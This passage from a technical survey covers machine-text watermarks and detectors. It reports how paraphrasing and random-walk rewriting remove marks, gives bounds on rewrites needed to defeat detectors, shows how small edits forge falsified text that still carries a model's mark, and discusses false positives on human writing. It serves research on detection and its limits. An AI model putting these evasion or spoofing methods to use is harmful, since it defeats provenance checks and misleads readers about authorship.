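The theorem also doesn't rule out a watermark that survives every faithful paraphrase, because the walk may change the text's meaning. If a prompt asks for a story, the watermark could be in the characters' names, and the adversary might have to rename them to remove it. The theorem allows this as long as the story is just as good.

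### Testing the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 200-token continuations that Llama2-7B wrote for news articles. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, and GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly. Both final averages are just below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, so many individual texts were probably still above it. If the walk had fully mixed, the averages would have been close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that small changes can greatly weaken a watermark, but not that they do so in the way the proof describes.

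Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the assumptions separately. They couldn't calculate the mixing time, so they looked for traces of the starting text. For each prompt, they took two responses, edited one repeatedly, and asked a language model which response the result had come from. If the walk had mixed, the model could have done no better than chance. Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the source in the other 53.

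This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them. It is much weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because a story can keep its plot, and so remain traceable, after losing the word choices that carried the watermark. In the same study, rewriting one sentence at a time removed the SIR watermark from 75% of texts, although every text remained traceable.

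Automatic judges were poor at predicting whether people would think an altered text had kept the original's quality. On 795 altered texts that people had compared with their originals, the best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77.4%, but it was too expensive to use for long series of rewrites. The judge used in the removal tests scored 69.8%, and people disagreed with about a third of its approvals.

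The removal tests covered three watermarks and seven kinds of change, from single words to whole documents. One of the watermarks, Adaptive, marks only the less predictable tokens. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if the text's final score fell within the normal range for unmarked text. For up to 20 successful removals per combination, volunteers then judged whether the new text was at least as good as the original. The last two columns below give estimates of how often the adversary both removed the mark and kept the quality.

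| Watermark | Removed, average | After human review, average | After human review, best kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10.3% | 4.5% | 18.1% |
| SIR | 43.8% | 16.7% | 48.6% |
| KGW | 24.3% | 10.2% | 22.7% |
| All three | 26.1% | 10.5% | 29.8% |

The last column is a fairer measure of the threat than the fall from 26.1% to 10.5% that Harel-Canada and colleagues emphasise, because an adversary would not choose a kind of change at random. But it is less certain, since it shows the best of seven results, each based on 20 reviews or fewer. The quality standard was also strict, so an adversary who would accept a slightly worse essay would succeed more often.

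They also doubt that the good answers are connected. If one good response to a prompt is the plot of *Star Wars* and another is that of *The Lord of the Rings*, the texts halfway between them are likely to be a muddle that a strict judge would reject. They suggest that making larger changes, or allowing brief drops in quality, might connect such answers.

### Whether stronger models change the picture

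The judges and rewriting models in those tests date from 2024 or earlier. Results from 2026 suggest that watermarks are easier to remove than the 10.5% figure implies, though not because random walks now mix.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared several ways of removing six watermarks from the output of three small open models. On web text, a step-by-step search guided by quality scores removed an average of 79% of the marks that the verifier had initially detected. A simpler method, a single rewrite by a language model, removed 87%. Of all texts, 36% lost the mark and also passed an automatic quality check after the search, compared with 69% after the single rewrite.

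No human raters took part, and the quality check was the kind of judge that Harel-Canada and colleagues had found unreliable. In their tests, about a quarter of a related judge's approvals were wrong. At that error rate, the single rewrite would still have succeeded on roughly half of the texts.

Other tests give conflicting results for particular schemes. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), one paraphrase removed every KGW and Unigram mark that the verifier had initially detected, and 58 of 59 SynthID marks. But the verifier had initially detected only 17% of the Unigram texts and 20% of the SynthID texts, so these marks were weak and a small change could push them below the threshold. *Vaporizer* (2026), by contrast, found Unigram, the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, the most resistant of those it tested, though it also calls neural paraphrasing a major threat.

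Newer judges can still be unreliable, but in Kaliutau's experiment a short checklist in the prompt prevented nearly all of a model's errors. The experiment concerned meaning rather than overall quality, but it suggests that some of the errors in *Sandcastles in the Storm* came from how the researchers used the judges. No published test appears to repeat the human review with current models.

Repeated rewriting by one model may not mix at all. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they soon fell into short cycles. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more versions, and whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual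 sentences kept recurring. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such cycles largely persist even when the prompts or models alternate.

A rewriting process that cycles between two versions of a sentence violates the theorem's conditions, but it could still remove a watermark. If many different wordings lead to the same two versions, the result no longer depends on the wording that carried the mark. Removal requires only that the final text be independent of the key. Mixing over every good answer guarantees this, but most token watermarks can be removed with much less. A watermark tied to meaning might survive the cycle because the rewriting model is meant to preserve meaning.

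The walk also matters less as unmarked models improve, because anyone who has an unmarked model as good as the marked one can get an answer from it instead of rewriting marked text.

### Rewriting towards human text

Removing a watermark is easier than making a text look human. A random walk that mixes perfectly produces text from the rewriting program's stationary distribution, which a detector may still recognise as machine text. To defeat every human-versus-machine detector, that stationary distribution must match the distribution of human writing.

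*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* gives conditions under which it would. The theorem fixes the prompt, the number and order of the sentences, and a finite list of acceptable phrasings for each sentence. At each step, the adversary picks a sentence at random and redraws its phrasing from that sentence's list. A language model scores each complete text, and a number β controls how strongly those scores affect the choice of phrasing. If the model assigns one version twice the probability of another, that version appears twice as often in the long run when β = 1 and four times as often when β = 2. When β = 0, all versions are equally likely. The adversary estimates the β that best matches a sample of human writing.

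The speed of convergence depends on the spectral gap γ. After k steps, the total variation distance from the walk's final distribution is at most

C(1 − γ)^k,

where C depends on how rare the rarest text is in that distribution. In the bridge example, each step after the first multiplies the distance by 2/3, so the gap is 1/3. Bottlenecks make the gap smaller. So does rejecting proposals: if the adversary accepts only half of them at random, the gap halves.

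There is a simple benchmark for the case in which each sentence's score doesn't depend on the other sentences. If the text has n sentences and the adversary accepts each proposed change with probability τ, the distance after k attempts is at most

n·exp(−τk/n).

The proof depends only on which sentences the adversary has redrawn. Once every sentence has had an accepted change, none of the original wording remains. The probability that a given sentence has had no accepted change is (1 − τ/n)^k, which is at most exp(−τk/n). Summing over the n sentences gives the bound.

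For a 12-sentence text and an acceptance rate of one half, the bound is 0.99 after 60 attempts, which is nearly useless, and 0.049 after 132. If the final distribution is human writing, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.55 on a single text after 132 attempts.

Having many texts would help the detector, but the adversary can halve the bound with only seventeen more attempts per text. If the distance halves too, the earlier guarantee for independent posts requires four times as many texts.

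The benchmark also helps explain the slow mixing in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. Replacing one word at a time in a 500-word text would take about 4,600 steps to bring the bound down to 0.05, even if the adversary accepted every change. The word-by-word walks in that study stopped after 1,000 steps, and that many random replacements would leave about 14% of the words in a 500-word text untouched. Whole-document rewriting changes far more at each step, but the texts rewritten this way also stayed traceable, presumably because they kept much of their content.

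### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem requires every combination of the listed phrasings to be acceptable, but a phrasing that works in one combination can fail in another. In the bridge passage, "Engineers carried out an inspection on Monday" is a reasonable first sentence if the second is "The bridge is safe". But if the second is "It is safe", the reader doesn't know what "it" refers to. Removing this combination from the set breaks the structure that the proof relies on, and removing many such combinations could create bottlenecks or islands.

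Human answers must also stay within the set. People merge sentences, reorder them and use phrasings that nobody listed. If 30% of human answers fall outside the set, the distance can't drop below 0.3, no matter how long the adversary keeps rewriting.

The assumption about β is even stronger. Human writing must match the scoring model's probabilities exactly, apart from this one number, and the number must be the same for every prompt. Suppose the scoring model assigns two phrasings equal probability, but people choose the first 80% of the time. Every value of β gives each phrasing a probability of one half, which leaves a distance of 0.3. The study acknowledges that training the scoring model on human text doesn't make the assumption true.

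If the assumption holds, the error in estimating β shrinks with the square root of the number of human samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. More rewriting can't correct a bad estimate, because the walk would settle on the wrong distribution and further steps could take it away from human writing.

Sadasivan and colleagues had to assume that a paraphraser writes as people do. The convergence theorem instead assumes that the scoring model captures how people write, up to one adjustable number. This assumption is more specific and easier to test, but the study is purely theoretical and doesn't test it on real writing.

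A second version of the theorem does not use the shared number. Instead, the adversary chooses, from a list of rewriting rules, the one that least changes a sample of human answers to the same prompt. The list must include a rule that leaves the true human distribution unchanged. The number of answers the theorem requires grows in proportion to the number of possible texts. Twelve sentences with four phrasings each make about 17 million texts. Even if a single rewrite erased every trace of the original, the theorem would require about 15 billion human answers to that prompt to reduce the sampling error to 0.05.

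## When a protected region contains human writing

The rewriting theorems concern an adversary who makes machine text more like human writing. A certificate can cause false positives, because the detector must flag every text within a machine text's certified radius, even one that a person wrote.

A protected region with a small radius rarely contains human writing. Someone writing independently will almost never come within six edits of a 200-token machine text, unless both are something like a form letter. Overlap is more likely with short answers, and with the very large regions needed to cover paraphrasing. A detector that protected every faithful rewording of a machine-written answer would have to flag a student who made the same points in other words.

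### How overlap limits a certificate

Let M be the distribution of machine texts and H that of human texts. Let A be any permitted rewriting, meaning a rule that replaces each text with one from its permitted set, and let A(M) be the distribution of the rewritten machine texts. The inequality behind the AUROC bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, applied to the rewritten texts and their total variation distance (TV) from human writing, gives

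TPR after A ≤ FPR + TV(A(M), H).

If a machine text has a certificate, A cannot change its verdict. The certified true positive rate, the share of machine texts that the detector both flags and certifies, is therefore no higher than the rate after A. This is true of every permitted rewriting, so the most human-like one sets the limit:

certified TPR ≤ FPR + the smallest TV(A(M), H) over all permitted A.

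Suppose people and a model answer a question about the bridge as follows:

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is safe." | 55% | 10% |
| "The bridge remains safe." | 5% | 60% |
| "Inspectors found no defects." | 40% | 30% |

The TV is 0.55, and a detector that flags only "The bridge remains safe" catches 60% of the model's answers at a 5% false positive rate. But replacing one word turns that sentence into the answer people give most often. To certify the original sentence to a radius of 1, the detector must flag both, which raises the true positive rate to 70% and the false positive rate to 60%.

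An adversary who changes "remains" to "is" in five out of six cases leaves a TV of 0.1, so the inequality gives the same gap of 10 points. If the detector may flag at most 5% of people's answers, the inequality would allow it to certify up to 15% of the model's. But the detector can certify none of the three answers, because even the one with the lowest false positive rate, "Inspectors found no defects", would make it flag 40% of people's answers.

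The same limit applies to each group of writers separately, as in Garland's analysis of student populations, except that the distance is now measured after the best permitted rewriting. Suppose that allowing the adversary 20 edits per text reduces this distance from 0.9 to 0.5 for some group. A detector that catches 80% of unedited machine texts need not flag any of the group's texts, but one certified to catch 80% of machine texts even after up to 20 edits must flag at least 30% of them.

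These distances also depend on the assignment. Garland argues that a tightly constrained task, such as a 500-word summary of a set article, brings student and machine writing closer together than a personal reflection does. A radius that is safe for one assignment could therefore cause false accusations in another.

Nobody appears to have measured the smallest total variation (TV) distance for real texts. Testing a detector on one paraphraser gives a lower bound on the TV distance for that paraphraser only, and another permitted rewriting may come closer to human writing.

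### Deriving a conformal threshold

Conformal calibration, the ranking method described earlier, starts by fixing the false positive rate on human text. The proof needs n human texts for calibration and assumes that they and the new human text are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Texts drawn independently from the same population are exchangeable, and the words within each text may depend on one another in any way.

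Under exchangeability, the new text's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. To limit false positives to α, set the threshold at the k-th lowest calibration score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags the new text only if it ranks above place k. There are n + 1 − k such places, so

P(false positive) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

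Tied scores don't weaken the bound. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* by breaking ties at random. A 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration texts and a 0.1% limit at least 999, since k would otherwise exceed n.

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new texts, but a school has only one calibration set. In simulations by Janga and Zhan with 1,000 calibration texts and a 1% target, the middle 95% of thresholds had true rates between 0.52% and 1.78%.

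It also covers only one test per text. Twelve independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would flag about 11% of human texts at least once. Mandap and colleagues solve this by running each test at a twelfth of that rate, which raises the minimum number of calibration texts to 1,199.

### New writers and edited texts

If the new text comes from a different population H′, its place in the ranking is no longer random and the proof fails. Mandap and colleagues show that the false positive rate can then be as high as

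α + TV(H, H′),

provided the new text is independent of the calibration set. An institution would need an upper limit on that distance to use this bound, and a small sample of new texts can't supply one.

The false positive rate can exceed its target for some kinds of human writing even when the calibration data includes them. Janga and Zhan set one threshold for a mixture of Wikipedia passages, news and product reviews, aiming for 5% false positives. On 50-token passages, a log-likelihood detector flagged 13.2% of the human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news. The bound applies only to the mixture, not to each source. Zhu and colleagues found higher false positive rates when they calibrated on a single kind of writing, such as BBC news, and tested on others. They oppose using their method's results as direct evidence for punishing anyone.

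Editing can break exchangeability, just as a change of population can. If students run their essays through a grammar checker and the calibration texts never went through one, the two are not exchangeable. Selection can also break exchangeability, for example if someone queries the detector and then submits a human text chosen for its score.

If the institution knows the edits, it can apply them to the calibration texts too. If it knows only that they fall within a stated set, it could replace each calibration score with the highest score that any permitted edit of that text could produce, then use the same formula for k. The detector would then flag at most a share α of human texts after any permitted edit.

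This protection and certificates for machine text limit each other. As with the embedding certificates, regions with opposite verdicts cannot overlap, so a human text protected against r edits and a machine text certified against r edits must be more than 2r edits apart.

### Testing altered human text

Most robustness tests alter only the machine text and compare it with untouched human text, but Shill and Nandi altered both. They ran nine detectors on two benchmarks, RAID and DetectRL, each with 1,440 human and 720 machine documents. They used eleven kinds of alteration on RAID and seven on DetectRL. They set each threshold using half of the unaltered human documents, and the detectors flagged about 1% of the other half, as intended.

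In 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, the AUROC appeared to rise when only the machine text was altered, but none of these was a significant gain once the human text was altered the same way. For instance, the log-likelihood detector's AUROC on RAID rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when the machine text contained invisible characters. It was 0.576 when the human text contained them too, because the detector was mostly responding to the characters.

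To show how this would affect writers, the table gives the share of human documents flagged after invisible characters are inserted, at thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. Log-rank scores each token by its rank among the model's predictions, and Lastde treats token likelihoods as a time series.

| Detector | RAID | DetectRL |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 98% | 100% |
| Log-rank | 81% | 100% |
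| Binoculars | 62% | 31% |
| Lastde | 10% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 2% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with two Falcon models | 100% | 99% |
| RADAR | 0% | 2% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0% | 0% |

The Falcon version, which was run in addition to the nine detectors, did better than the GPT-Neo version on unaltered text but far worse here. The two versions based on GPT-2 flagged almost no human documents.

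Simple text cleanup can reduce these false positives. Stripping the invisible characters restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate back to 1%. Collapsing repeated spaces reversed another alteration. Replacing look-alike letters also helped, but using the full Unicode table of look-alikes raised false positives on ordinary human text for four of the nine detectors.

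No cleaning step can undo changes of wording. Synonym substitution changed a median of 21% of the words, or about 42 in a 200-word text, and cut Binoculars' true positive rate from 74% to 30%. It hardly ever caused false positives, because it made human text look more human too, not just machine text. Polishing by a language model did cause them, with the nine detectors flagging between 5% and 14% of polished human documents on DetectRL. It is debatable whether all of those verdicts are wrong, since a model had chosen some of the words.

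The older paraphraser DIPPER no longer hid machine text from most detectors. On RAID, it raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, although all nine caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. On DetectRL, five detectors caught more machine texts after paraphrasing than before. DIPPER seems to leave its own recognisable style. By contrast, Shill and Nandi cite a program trained specifically for evasion that reduced average detection to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

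The choice of generator affected detection more than the alterations did for eight of the nine detectors. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on one set of ChatGPT texts and 0.430 on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older open model. All the texts were in English and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current models.

### Voting over paraphrases

Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing as a defence, because an adversary can tune a document to evade a detector but can't control how the defender's paraphraser will reword it. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine documents and scored those instead of the originals. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when the machine text had already been paraphrased.

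The procedure resembles randomized smoothing with paraphrasing in place of deletion. It shrank the average score gap between machine and human documents from 4.80 to 1.18, because the paraphraser gave both kinds of text its own style. This makes it difficult to certify a detector against paraphrases this way, since a random change that makes all versions of a machine text look alike can also make them harder to distinguish from human text.

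No paraphraser avoids this entirely. Applying the same random rewriting to human and machine text can never increase the TV between them, however many paraphrases the detector uses. Voting could still improve a poor detector, but it could not outperform the best possible detector applied to the original texts.

### Text derived from a marked original

A watermark largely avoids the conflict between certificates and false positives, because the key determines which texts the verifier flags. In the earlier green-list example, a 200-token marked text had 150 green tokens and a certificate for 21 edits. A human text of the same length, written without the key, would have about 100 green tokens and would need about 29 more to be flagged. The overlap inequality still holds for each key, but its machine distribution consists of text marked with that key, which stays far from human writing after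 21 edits.

Soundness protects a human author only if the text is independent of the key. Text made by editing marked output is not independent, and the robustness guarantee then makes it harder to tell what the model wrote. The "not" added to the bridge passage is the smallest example of such an edit.

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, demonstrated this with a marked biography of Alan Turing. They changed his birth year from 1912 to 1950, made him American and replaced his work in chemistry with musicology. The z-score was 5.98 before and after. They then asked GPT-4 to make other marked texts false or reverse their meaning by changing fewer than three words in each, and 94% stayed above the threshold of 4. Of 100 results they checked by hand, 92 were fluent and had inaccurate or opposite content.

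This follows from the counting certificate. When splits depend on one earlier token, the text in the worked example stays flagged after any ten substitutions, and changing a date and a nationality takes only two. Pang and colleagues conclude that a more robust watermark lets a forger make more edits before detection fails. In another test, a typical 200-token text stayed flagged after they inserted 40 offensive tokens.

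An edit can also reverse the tone of a whole passage without removing the watermark. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an edit turned praise into harsh criticism but lowered the share of green words only from 0.95 to 0.85. If half the vocabulary is green, a share of 0.85 in 100 tokens is still seven standard deviations above chance. A reader who trusted the verifier would blame the model's provider for the criticism.

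Such a verdict is not always clearly wrong. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) points out that the boundary between a forgery and an edited watermarked text is uncertain, and that the original model still has to write most of the words. The verifier correctly detects that much of the wording came from the model, but it is a mistake to infer from this that the model made the claim.

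### Pairing a robust mark with a fragile one

Pang and colleagues suggest adding a digital signature, which any edit breaks, to the robust watermark. *Bileve* (2024) put a signature into the text itself alongside a statistical mark. Feng, Zhang and colleagues later tested Bileve in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), and its signature failed on 91.1% of unedited texts. The signature covered token numbers, which often changed when the delivered text was split into tokens again. *DualGuard* (2025) also uses two streams of marks, and is designed to trace forgeries as well as detect them.

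Feng and colleagues' own scheme, Cocktail, puts two green-list signals into every token, each with its own key. The robust signal's list depends on the preceding token, so one edit disturbs only a couple of scores. The fragile signal's list depends on all the preceding text, so one edit scrambles every later list. The generator and the verifier both ignore invisible characters, look-alike letters, capitalization and extra spaces when they compute the lists. The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

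- **Intact:** both signals are present.
- **Tampered:** only the robust signal is present.
- **No watermark:** the robust signal is absent.

The table gives results for news-style text from Llama-3.2-1B, all at a 1% false alarm rate. The ratios are the relative shares of the robust and fragile signals. For schemes with a single mark, the tampering test is whether a drop in the score reveals the edit.

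| Scheme | Attributed after DIPPER | Reversed sentiment noticed | Random substitutions noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 98.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| KGW | 86.0% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| SynthID | 91.2% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Cocktail, 1:1 | 82.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Cocktail, 4:1 | 92.4% | 97.2% | 89.5% |

Across two models and two datasets, Cocktail detected between 89.5% and 100% of the tampered texts, while no single watermark detected more than 23.1%. Its perplexity was similar to that of the other schemes. In these tests, DIPPER changed either the wording or the order, but not both, which may be why KGW survived much better than in the UWBench results above.

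These rates are measurements and do not guarantee that the verifier will notice every change. It may miss edits near the end of a text in particular, because they leave most of the fragile signal untouched. If a long inspection report ends with "The bridge is safe", somebody could add "not" to that sentence and might still get the verdict "Intact". Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest checking the final segments separately.

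The fragile signal also reacts to harmless changes. Someone who corrects a spelling mistake in the first line, or quotes only the second half of a marked text, will usually get the verdict "Tampered", just as a forger would. A reader would still need the original to find out whether the meaning changed.
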